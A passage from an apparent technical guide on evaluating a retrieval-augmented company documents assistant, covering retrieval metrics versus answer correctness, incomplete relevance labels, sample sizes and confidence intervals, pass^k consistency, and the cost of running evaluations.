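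For the diagnosis, the team also has to decide what counts as finding the evidence. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. On 115 deliberately difficult examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro classified sufficiency with 93% accuracy, compared with 81% for searching the passages for the reference answer.

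The model can judge sufficiency without a reference answer, so a team can run the check on production traces. But passages can be sufficient to answer a question and still be wrong. Last year's handbook gives a definite answer about parental leave, so it passes even if that answer is out of date. For the documents assistant, the evidence should count as found only if it comes from a current document and applies to the employee's group.

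In Joren and colleagues' tests, leading models from 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Sometimes the model knew the answer from training, filled a gap in the passages or guessed well on a yes-or-no question, and sometimes the sufficiency label was wrong. A model is unlikely to have learned a company's internal rules in training, so the ten correct answers without evidence may be lucky guesses, and an assistant that guesses about contractors' leave will eventually be wrong.

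Retrieved passages can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Newer models may behave differently, but the team can test its own model by removing the relevant passage and leaving the others in place.

If the documents contain the answer but the retriever missed it, the model is right to reply "I found nothing", but the product has still failed. The nine false reports of finding nothing in the error analysis could therefore come from either retrieval or generation. The team should fix the search if the retriever missed the evidence, and look at the prompt or the model if the retriever found it. Pushing the model to refuse less would help only if the evidence had been retrieved.

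### How well retrieval scores predict answers

A team could choose a retriever without generating answers if retrieval scores predicted answer quality well. Published correlations between the two range from about zero to fairly strong, and much of the difference comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) compared retrieval scores with answer scores across questions from five sets of tasks. It measured how far the two rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 0 when rankings are unrelated. The generator, T5-small, has only 60 million parameters and read 50 passages at a time. With the benchmark's own relevance labels, τ was only 0.01 to 0.22. Those labels apply to whole Wikipedia articles, so every passage from the right article counted as relevant, even if it didn't contain the answer. When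 only passages containing the reference answer counted as relevant, τ was 0.22 to 0.41 on the three task sets where this was possible.

Their method, eRAG, gives the generator one passage at a time and uses the quality of each answer as the passage's label. This raised τ to between 0.30 and 0.64. The method needs reference answers and a model run for every passage. It may also give no credit to two passages that answer a question only when used together.

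Trappolini and colleagues kept the question fixed and varied the passages, which is closer to what a team does when it compares retrievers. For each question, they drew ten sets of five passages and had six open models answer from each set. They ranked the outcomes with correct answers first, refusals second and wrong answers last, and checked whether a retrieval metric put the sets in the same order. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, nDCG's rank correlation with the outcomes averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.75. Precision, which ignores the order of the passages, correlated more strongly than nDCG in all 30 and averaged 0.58.

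In this experiment eRAG did worse than nDCG in all 30 combinations, contrary to the earlier study. Trappolini and colleagues suggest two reasons: eRAG doesn't account for the harm done by misleading passages, and they implemented it with ROUGE, a weak measure of answer quality. Their design also favours ordinary relevance labels, because half of the passage sets contained nothing relevant and any answer from those sets counted as wrong, even if it matched the reference. A metric could therefore do fairly well just by detecting whether a relevant passage was present.

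Another of their experiments shows that standard retrieval metrics can miss differences that affect accuracy. They gave each model one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Some irrelevant passages were harmless, while others usually led the model to attempt an answer when given on their own. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the misleading passages, although recall, precision and nDCG were the same. For the parental-leave question, the canteen menu would probably be harmless, but the rules for adoption leave might not be.

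The researchers' alternative metric, UDCG, accounts for this. For each passage, it uses the probability that the model answers when given that passage alone. It adds this probability to the score if the passage is relevant and subtracts a third of it if the passage is irrelevant. Its average correlation was 0.64. Computing it requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial APIs don't provide.

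Even ideal retrieval didn't ensure correct answers. For 87% of the questions, at least one of the first 25 passages was relevant. When the researchers used the labels to pick the best five of the 25, the models answered only 72% to 78% of all questions correctly.

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025) found a weaker link in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* They measured how much the retrieved passages improved an answer over the same model's answer without them. The improvement had a small positive correlation with nDCG, and the correlation shrank as they added more passages. However, they scored each answer by its BERTScore similarity to the closest relevant document, which can stay high even when a figure in the answer is wrong.

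The choice of retriever can matter even when the correlation across questions is weak. Some questions are easy without any passages and others are hard even with perfect ones, which obscures the effect of retrieval on individual questions even when better search raises the average. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the same three researchers kept Llama 3 8B as the generator and changed only how it got its two passages. The average F1 score, here the word overlap with the reference answer, was 0.33 with keyword search, 0.40 when a second model reordered the keyword results, and 0.48 with embedding-based search.

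They also tried to predict success without labels, from signals such as the search engine's score for its top result. When the model read two passages, no single signal had a correlation above 0.20 with the improvement from retrieval, or above 0.30 with answer quality. Combining several kinds of signal helped, but these results give a team little reason to rely on the search engine's scores.

An average improvement can also hide losses. In the study by Dado and colleagues, retrieval improved answers on average but made them worse on more than 30% of the questions in HotpotQA, which often require combining facts from several articles. A team should therefore look at the questions where a new retriever makes answers worse as well as those where it improves them.

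Levy and colleagues built a test framework called LASAGNA and used it to run 167 configurations of a RAG pipeline. For the 113 configurations with both an nDCG@10 score and a faithfulness score, the correlation between the two was −0.01. This doesn't show that retrieval has no effect on answers, because they measured nDCG on 93 questions and faithfulness on 56 different ones. More importantly, faithfulness doesn't measure correctness, since an answer can be faithful to bad passages.

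In their comparison of four complete pipelines, the one with the highest nDCG, 0.86, also had the most answers that exactly matched the reference, 16%. The pipeline with the highest faithfulness score, 0.92 compared with 0.74 for the first, matched on only 10%. The gap in exact matches is only two or three answers out of 43, and exact matching penalises wordy replies, so it doesn't show that the first pipeline was correct more often. The faithfulness scores don't show that the other pipeline was better either.

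### When relevance labels are incomplete

Nobody can check every passage in a company's documents against every test question, so some relevant passages stay unlabelled. Scoring software usually treats these as irrelevant, which favours the retriever whose results people labelled. Suppose a specialist labelled the old retriever's results and marked only one passage as relevant, the handbook section that sets parental leave at twelve weeks. If a new retriever instead returns an FAQ page with the same rule, its measured recall is 0, although the assistant's answer is just as good.

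The usual remedy is pooling, in which the team combines the top results from both retrievers, removes duplicates and has the specialist label them without knowing which retriever returned each passage. This makes the comparison fair, but neither retriever gets a lower score for relevant passages that both missed. A third retriever may return unlabelled passages, so the team should check what share of each retriever's top results has labels before comparing scores.

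Even large evaluations have incomplete labels. At TREC 2025, human assessors labeled passages for only 22 of the 105 questions, and for at most three retrieval submissions from each team. Upadhyay and colleagues also had a group of language models label passages. Systems ranked similarly by average score under both sets of labels, but the two sets disagreed more on individual questions. Model labels like these are therefore better suited to comparing retrievers than to explaining a single failure.

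Some model labels are less reliable. When Salemi and Zamani used Mistral 7B to label passages, the resulting retrieval scores barely correlated with answer quality on most of their task sets. Levy and colleagues discarded context recall, a judged metric that estimates how much of the reference answer the passages support, because it was systematically unreliable with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

Random checks are a poor way to find missing labels. Levy and colleagues enlarged their collection from about 5,000 to 200,000 documents and assumed that the added documents were irrelevant to the test questions. To test this, they had a model judge 100 pairs of a question and an added document, half of them chosen because the two shared words. The model found no relevant documents and nine partly relevant ones. But if one in 1,000 of the added documents were relevant to a given question, that question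 would have almost 200 unlabelled relevant documents, and a sample of 100 pairs would probably miss them. Checking the unlabelled passages that a retriever ranks highest is more informative, because those are the ones that change its score.

Labels should also refer to a document and the exact sentences containing the answer, rather than to a passage number. If the team later splits the documents differently, passage numbers become useless, but a program can still check which of the new passages include those sentences. When labels apply to whole documents and several retrieved passages come from the same one, the team should count that document once, as Levy and colleagues did. Otherwise, repeated hits can push nDCG above 1.

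### When an agent searches several times

An agent may search, read the results and then write another query. Suppose an employee asks whether unpaid leave can follow parental leave directly. The agent finds the parental-leave policy with its first search and the unpaid-leave policy with its second. Each search has a recall of 0.5, but their combined recall is 1. The team should therefore compute recall on the combined results of all searches, counting each passage once.

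Combined recall rises almost automatically when an agent searches more. An agent that reads 50 passages in ten searches will usually find more of the evidence than an agent that reads five passages in one search, but it also costs more and takes longer. The team should report the number of searches, the amount of text read and the response time alongside recall. If the agent found the necessary evidence in its second search and then ran eight more, it retrieved well enough but stopped too late.

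An agent can also find a passage and then drop it, since some pipelines check or filter their evidence before the final answer. In one case reported by Levy and colleagues, such a step removed 14 of 15 passages for a question that required several facts. To diagnose an agent's failures, evaluators therefore need to record both whether any search found the evidence and whether it was still in the text from which the model wrote its answer.

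In a separate test of individual techniques, the same researchers found that a three-round loop raised faithfulness by 0.05, lowered nDCG@10 by 0.015 and added about eight seconds per question. Whether the loop is worthwhile depends on how many more answers are correct, which neither metric measures.

Comparing two search engines is harder with an agent because the results of one search affect the next query. The team can replay the queries from old traces on a new search engine, which is cheap and will expose a serious loss of recall. But the agent might have written different queries if it had seen the new results, so the final comparison has to use complete runs. It should include questions that the documents don't answer, to see whether the agent gives up and says so or keeps searching until it finds something that looks like an answer.

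### Matching the metric to the change

The evidence supports using retrieval metrics to reject retrievers that clearly miss the necessary passages, and using answer correctness to choose among the rest. What to measure first depends on what the team changed:

| Change | Measure first | Then check |
|---|---|---|
| Index, such as longer passages | Recall@k on the full document collection | Correctness of answers |
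| Search model | Recall@k, with k set to what the generator reads | Correctness where the passages changed |
| Answer prompt | Correctness, faithfulness and refusals, using saved passages | Complete runs, if the prompt also affects search |
| Generator | The same measures, using saved passages | Complete runs with more and fewer passages |
| Agent's search strategy | Correctness on complete runs | Combined recall, searches and response time |

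Saved passages keep retrieval constant, so a difference between two prompts' answers can't come from the search. They don't work for testing a prompt that rewrites the employee's question before searching, because the rewritten question would retrieve different passages.

The team should test index changes on the full collection, because a retriever that works well with 5,000 documents may perform poorly with 200,000. In the LASAGNA experiments, a fairly simple pipeline had the best nDCG@10 with 5,000 and 15,000 documents. A more elaborate one led from 25,000 onwards and was 13.7% ahead at 200,000, although the differences at intermediate sizes were less certain. The team should also test its changes in combination. When Levy and colleagues measured three retrieval techniques separately, the results suggested a combined improvement of 47%, but using all three together gave only 17%.

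The choice of metrics depends on which labels are available. If the team has reference answers but no passage labels, it can measure correctness and check whether the retrieved passages contain the key figure, as a rough substitute for recall. If it has passage labels but no reference answers, it can measure recall and faithfulness, but a wrong answer could still score well if the model relied on a misleading passage. If it has neither, it can use judges of sufficiency and faithfulness to help pick traces for a specialist to read.

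If the specialist has time for only one kind of label, reference answers are usually the better choice. They remain valid when the team replaces the index, the retriever or the generator, as long as the company's policy stays the same. Passage labels become worthwhile when the team expects to compare many retrievers.

Suppose the team wants to try 20 index settings on 200 questions. Measuring recall takes 4,000 searches and no generated text. Measuring correctness for every setting would take 4,000 answers and a judgement of each. The team could drop the 15 settings with clearly lower recall and generate 1,000 answers for the other five. If two of those five differ by only a point or two of recall, the team should choose between them by the correctness of their answers. If the two retrieve identical passages for 150 of the questions, the team can concentrate on the other 50, because any difference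 on the 150 comes from variation between runs.

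## How many test cases and repeated runs a decision needs

The number of test cases a team needs depends on what it has to decide. To catch a regression before a release, it needs enough cases to detect a drop of the size it cares about. To choose between two new prompts that cost the same, it can take the higher-scoring one, because a wrong choice does little harm when the two are nearly equal. To rule out a rare but serious failure, such as a reply that reveals a colleague's sick leave, it needs hundreds or thousands of cases, even if they all pass.

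### The margin of error of a pass rate

If the documents assistant passes 80 of 100 cases, another 100 cases of the same kind might give 76 or 85. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a pass rate p on n independent cases,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Here that is about 8 points, so the true pass rate could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error alongside every score. The standard error formula treats the cases as a random sample of all the questions the team could have asked.

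The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, an approximation that the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using it for small samples. In their simulations with 100 cases, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The simulated accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, including the extremes, where the approximation is worst. For instance, if an assistant passes 20 of 20 cases, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

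Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval in which all pass rates start out equally likely. For 20 passes out of 20, both intervals have a lower end of 84%. For 80 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 71% to 87%, almost the same as the interval from the normal approximation. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, so the team might as well use it every time.

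### Detecting a three-point drop

Real regressions can be small, as with the instruction to be less wordy in Claude Code. Suppose a new prompt lowers the assistant's true pass rate from 80% to 77%. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, known as 80% power. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the drop has to be 2.8 standard errors wide. If each version answers its own random sample of questions, this requires

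n = 2.8² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900 cases per version.

If both versions answer the same cases and their verdicts differ on 10% of them, it requires

n = 2.8² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870 cases.

Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both versions. With separate samples, one version may get more of the hard questions by chance. Testing both versions on the same cases makes that luck affect both scores equally, so it cancels out and only the cases with different verdicts add noise. If the verdicts were unrelated, the versions would disagree on about 34% of the cases, and pairing would not reduce the noise.

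The team should check its assumption of 10%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives a rule of thumb from comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, which would put the figure at p(1 − p), or 16% for a pass rate of 80%. Two prompts for the same model may well produce fewer disagreements than two different models do. The team can count the disagreements in an earlier comparison, and can run the current version twice to see how often its results differ.

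| True drop from 80% | Separate samples, per version | Same cases, 10% disagreement | Same cases, 16% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,600 | 7,800 | 12,500 |
| 3 points | 2,900 | 870 | 1,400 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 310 | 500 |

Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. Because of an arithmetic error, the example uses 1/9 instead of 1/12 for the variance of the difference, and the correct result is about 730 questions. Most product teams have far fewer test cases than either number.

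With 200 cases, and verdicts that differ between the old and new prompts on 10% of them, the team can reliably detect only drops of about 6 points. Suppose 13 of those 20 cases passed only with the old prompt and 7 only with the new one, so the pass rate fell by three points. If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses split at least as unevenly as 13 to 7 about 26% of the time. A split of 15 to 5 or more uneven would happen only 4% of the time. In either case, the team can read all 20 pairs of replies, and will often learn more from them than from the significance test.

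The conventional 5% significance level and 80% power don't suit every decision. For a regression check, only drops matter, and a false alarm may lead to no more than an hour of reading. A team that accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm can detect 90% of three-point drops with about 730 shared cases. It would miss half as many of these drops as it would with the 870 cases above.

### Ruling out a rare failure

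If a failure occurs in a share f of replies, the chance of seeing none in n replies is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. A test of 300 cases with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. If employees asked the documents assistant 2,000 questions a month about absent colleagues, a 1% rate could mean 20 leaks a month. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 4,700 cases with no further failures.

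The rule assumes that the test catches every failure. In the invented audit, the original sick-leave test passed 6 of the 20 bad replies, or 30%. If a test misses 30% of leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1.4% after 300 passes. For this failure, checking the trace for personnel records is more useful than asking thousands of questions.

### Related cases count for less

These formulas assume independent cases. Suppose the team reaches 300 cases by writing ten phrasings of each of 30 questions. If the retriever can't find the passage on travel expenses, the assistant will probably fail most of the ten phrasings of that question. The following formula from survey research estimates how many independent cases the suite is worth:

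effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of cases in each group. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. It is 1 if the cases in a group always pass or fail together, and 0 if they are no more alike than cases from different groups. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 cases give only as much information as 300 / 5.5, or about 55, independent cases. At a pass rate of 80%, this raises the margin of error from 4.5 points to 10.6.

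The correction can be large. Miller reports that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a small mathematics model on problems that a program generates from templates. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

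On SWE-bench Verified, where the groups are software projects, ρ was typically only about 0.04. Even so, forty tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. A team should therefore estimate ρ from its own results, which can come from earlier versions of its application. Qiu used ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict the extra variation for a typical new one, and the prediction was within 3% when the tasks came from at least two projects.

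A suite with very few groups can't provide this estimate by itself. When Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling projects, the intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with tasks from two projects, and never with tasks from one. It is better to write questions about new policies before rephrasing existing ones.

When a team compares two versions, it matters whether the differences between them occur in groups. For instance, a new prompt might make the assistant misread tables and so fail all ten phrasings of the travel-expenses question. Those ten new failures would be evidence of only one problem.

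### False alarms from many metrics

Suppose a team watches 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, at least one will raise an alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Metrics calculated from the same replies usually move together, which lowers this figure, but it will still be well above 5%.

With 20 metrics, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each one from 5% to 0.25%. Detecting the three-point drop with 80% power would then take roughly 1,700 shared cases instead of 870. Choosing one metric in advance for the decision usually needs fewer cases. If another metric appears to get worse, the team can read the traces behind it or repeat the measurement on fresh cases.

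Choosing the best of many prompts by their test scores tends to overstate how good the winner is. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and the pass/fail results of any two differ on 10 of the same 100 cases. The best score will on average be about 4 percentage points above their true pass rate. Before announcing an improvement, the team should compare the winner with the current prompt on cases that weren't used to choose it.

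### New cases or repeated runs

Part of the variation in a pass rate comes from the choice of cases, and part from differences between runs of the same case. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use business software, has an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. If a team runs each of n cases K times,

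variance of the average = (variance between cases + variance between runs / K) / n.

Repeats reduce only the variation between runs, while new cases reduce both kinds. For the same number of runs, new cases are therefore at least as good. Repeats make sense when new cases are expensive to write and label, and most of the variation comes from the runs. In this invented comparison of two versions, the total variance per case is 0.10, and either 80% or 20% of it comes from the runs:

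| Test design | Standard error, 80% from runs | Standard error, 20% from runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cases, one run each | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 200 cases, four runs each | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 800 cases, one run each | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between runs usually adds more noise to the comparison than differences between questions. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the result to be statistically significant without pairing or repeated runs. Pairing, which compares the models' scores task by task, lowered this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs lowered it to between 2 and 4. However, differences between questions added more noise on a code-reasoning benchmark when the temperature was low. All of Wang's data come from tests that score correctness, so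 a team that grades style or tone should measure both sources of noise on its own test suite by running both versions a few times on the same cases.

Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores is a poor substitute for repeated runs, because it can change how well the model performs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two agent programs, ten times per setting, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In one of the programs, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

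The results still varied at temperature 0. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B searched a single file the first time and a whole directory the second, and only the second run solved the task. Across all settings, the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. These figures apply only to the same 500 tasks, because they leave out the variation between tasks. That is fine for a suite of fixed requirements. But if the tasks are meant to represent future use, even 1,000 runs can't show how much the result would change with different tasks.

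### Succeeding every time

Two products with the same pass rate can differ in consistency. The measure pass^k is the probability that a product succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If a product succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^8 is 90%. The team can find and fix failures that happen every time, but when a product fails occasionally on every task, any employee may get a wrong answer to any question.

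To estimate pass^k from m runs of a task with c successes, the team calculates the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With seven successes in ten runs, pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. The related measure pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, as tests can for code. By contrast, an employee who asks about parental leave usually gets one answer and has no way to tell whether it is correct.

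The measure pass^k became known through tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle customer-service conversations. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% in all eight attempts (pass^8). If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

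According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the original kinds of task on the first attempt. Sierra has corrected many of those tasks, so old and new scores aren't strictly comparable. A harder banking version from 2026 requires the agent to search 698 documents. GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the banking tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% in all four attempts.

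Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, tested 14 models on agent tasks such as coordinating several online services, with three runs per task. These are some of the results for the 199 tasks that all the models attempted:

| Model | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 57.8% |
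| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.3% | 40.2% |

The top three models have almost the same pass@3 score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is 12.6 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on pass^3. With 199 tasks, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 3 points for such a difference. Gemini's gap is about four times that, while the 2.6-point gap between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance.

Ye and colleagues also made the simulated services fail or respond slowly in up to 60% of calls. For the three models in this experiment, pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. A team whose assistant depends on a search service or a ticket system should include such faults in its repeated runs.

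Evaluators can also measure consistency separately from success. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With few runs, the result tends to be too high. A task with a 50% chance of success should score 0 but averages 0.33 over three runs. Across 15 models released over 24 months, the paper's overall reliability score, which includes consistency, improved much less than accuracy.

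Three runs per task can be enough to compare models over hundreds of tasks, but they are too few to judge any single task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports wide confidence intervals for individual questions even after 64 runs. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error after 64 runs is about 12 percentage points either way. For the few questions that the assistant must always get right, ten runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, and it takes about 300 runs without a failure to lower that limit to 1%.

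## What evaluation costs and how to run less of it

A team pays for evaluation in five ways: writing the cases, running the application on them, grading the outputs, taking up experts' time, and waiting for the results. Suppose the documents assistant has 300 test cases, and the team runs each one three times because the results vary. In this invented budget, a personnel specialist needs 20 minutes to write a case and two minutes to check an answer:

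| Task | How often | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 300 cases | Once | 100 hours |
| 900 runs at $0.05 each | Every change | $45 |
| 900 verdicts from a model judge at $0.01 each | Every change | $9 |
| Reading all 900 answers | Rarely | 30 hours |
| Waiting for 900 runs of 30 seconds | Every change | 7.5 hours one at a time, or 9 minutes with 50 at once |

If the team makes 20 changes a week and runs the full suite on each, the runs cost $900. Running only 60 cases on each change and the full suite once a week cuts this to 20 × $9 + $45 = $225. Having the specialist read all 900 answers once, at $60 an hour, costs $1,800, or 40 times as much as generating them.

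The small runs in the cheaper schedule catch only large drops, because with 60 cases and a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A smaller fault may go unnoticed until the weekly run, when any of 20 changes could be responsible. The team can find the change by testing the version halfway through the week's changes, then the one halfway through whichever half contains the fault, and so on. This takes about five rounds, and only the newly failing cases have to run. For six such cases with three runs each, the search costs $4.50.

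Grading can cost as much as the runs. With five narrow judges instead of one, the verdicts also cost $45 per change. The team can save money by skipping judges that don't apply. For example, it doesn't need the judge that looks for another group's rules when the same rule covers every employee.

On long tasks, the judge can cost more than the agent. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. An attempt at one paper with OpenAI's older model o1 cost about $400. Grading it cost $66 with the smaller o3-mini as the judge, but would have cost about $830 with o1. A variant that grades only the code, without running it, lowers the grading cost to $10 per paper.

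Repeated grading is sometimes unnecessary. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, ran each judge only once because the judges' average scores varied by at most 0.6% across three trial runs.

Writing good cases for long tasks is also expensive. *EvalBuilder* (2026) tests whether agents can do some of this work by giving them an expensive benchmark and asking them to build a cheaper one that still separates good solutions from bad ones. The specialist would still have to check the cases, since a wrong reference answer can mislead the team repeatedly.

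### What agent tests cost

Agents are expensive to test because each step calls the model again, usually with the text of all the earlier steps. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average, at prices from 24 September 2025.

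The price of a test depended heavily on the setup. On Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on websites, GPT-5 in an agent program called SeeAct cost $171. Claude Sonnet 4 in another, Browser-Use, cost $1,577, nine times as much. Their accuracy differed by only two points, which could easily be chance with 300 tasks. According to Hugging Face, the cheaper combination scored higher, 42% compared with 40%. Kapoor and colleagues present the difference in cost as an effect of the agent program, but the models also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which one caused it.

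Paying for a higher reasoning setting often didn't improve accuracy either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, accuracy stayed the same or fell. A product team should therefore try the cheaper setting before making the expensive one the default, for both the product and its tests.

Prices also change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Recording token counts as well as dollars lets a team recalculate old costs at new prices. The team also needs to account for discounts, since many providers charge less for text that repeats an earlier request. *OSWorld-Pro* reports that these discounts make a substantial difference for agents.

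More recent figures are no lower. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists costs retrieved in June 2026 for three leading models. One pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935. The 165 questions of GAIA, which require web searches and other tools, cost $122 to $1,305.

These figures are for a single run of each task. In April 2026 Hugging Face estimated that eight runs of everything in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would raise the total from $40,000 to about $320,000. Few decisions need eight runs of every model on every task. A team that wants to know pass^8 for its final candidate can run each task eight times with that candidate alone.

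Evaluations also take time to set up and run. Setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for it, and running the tasks one after another could take weeks. They cut the running time to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. They also paid for runs that they had to discard, because they discovered afterwards that one agent program's prompt contained examples from the benchmark. Running five cases and reading the traces before starting the full suite costs almost nothing and can catch mistakes like this.

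### Letting cost set the schedule

Husain divides evaluation into three levels and runs the cheaper ones more often. Unit tests are level 1, grading by models and people is level 2, and A/B tests are level 3. In an A/B test, different users get different versions of the product, and the team compares what they do. For the documents assistant, the schedule might look like this:

| Level | When | What the team does |
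|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit tests | Every change | Runs 60 cases and checks the replies with code |
| 2. Model and human grading | Weekly | Runs all 300 cases, has judges grade them, and gives the specialist a sample |
| 3. A/B test | After a major change | Gives half the employees the new version |

Even at level 1, the application has to generate the replies. When only a test changes, the team should run it on saved replies instead of paying for new ones.

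At level 2, Husain sent a colleague a spreadsheet of 25 to 50 outputs every few days to check a model judge's verdicts. At two minutes per output, each batch takes 50 to 100 minutes, which a specialist can fit alongside other work. Husain reads as many traces as possible at the start of a project and a smaller sample later.

An A/B test is the most burdensome level of evaluation because it takes time to set up and gives some users the worse version while it runs. Husain considers it suitable mainly for mature products. Employees could receive a wrong parental-leave deadline during the test, so the new version should pass the first two levels beforehand.

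### Choosing a subset: an agent at Meta

The team still has to decide which 60 cases to run on each change. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies this problem for an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's main benchmark has 519 pass-or-fail questions, and a full run takes about three hours.

She and Lin had the results of 574 past runs over 52 days. They used the 287 runs from the first 28 days to set up four methods and the 287 later runs to test them. For each later run, they used only some of the verdicts to estimate the pass rate on all 519 questions, then compared the estimate with the actual rate.

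Random sampling runs a random subset of the questions and uses their pass rate to estimate the pass rate for the full set. With caching, the team skips any question that has nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the past seven days and assumes its usual result.

A fixed subset contains the same questions every time. She and Lin chose theirs by difficulty, which they estimated with item response theory, a set of statistical models from the design of school and university exams. The simplest of these, the Rasch model, gives each version of the agent an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

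probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

A version has a 50% chance of passing a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance if the question is two units easier. A computer finds the abilities (θ) and difficulties (β) that best fit the table of past passes and failures. To choose 200 questions, She and Lin sorted all 519 by difficulty, divided the sorted list into 200 groups of two or three, and took the middle question from each group. The estimate weights each chosen question by the size of its group.

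Adaptive testing chooses each question after seeing the verdict on the previous one. If the agent passes a question of medium difficulty, the program raises its estimate of the agent's ability and picks a harder question. A question is most informative about ability when the chance of passing, p, is near 50%. Its information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%, because a pass was almost certain anyway.

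The pass rate on these questions can't serve as an overall score, because the program chooses questions that the agent has about an even chance of passing. To get an overall score, the program predicts the agent's chance of passing each question it didn't ask, based on the agent's estimated ability, and adds these predictions to the observed passes.

She and Lin also tried a version with several abilities, which allows an agent to be good at one kind of question and poor at another. The table gives the average error of each method, in percentage points of the pass rate:

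| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching (about the same number of questions) | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 |
| Random sampling | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Fixed subset by difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
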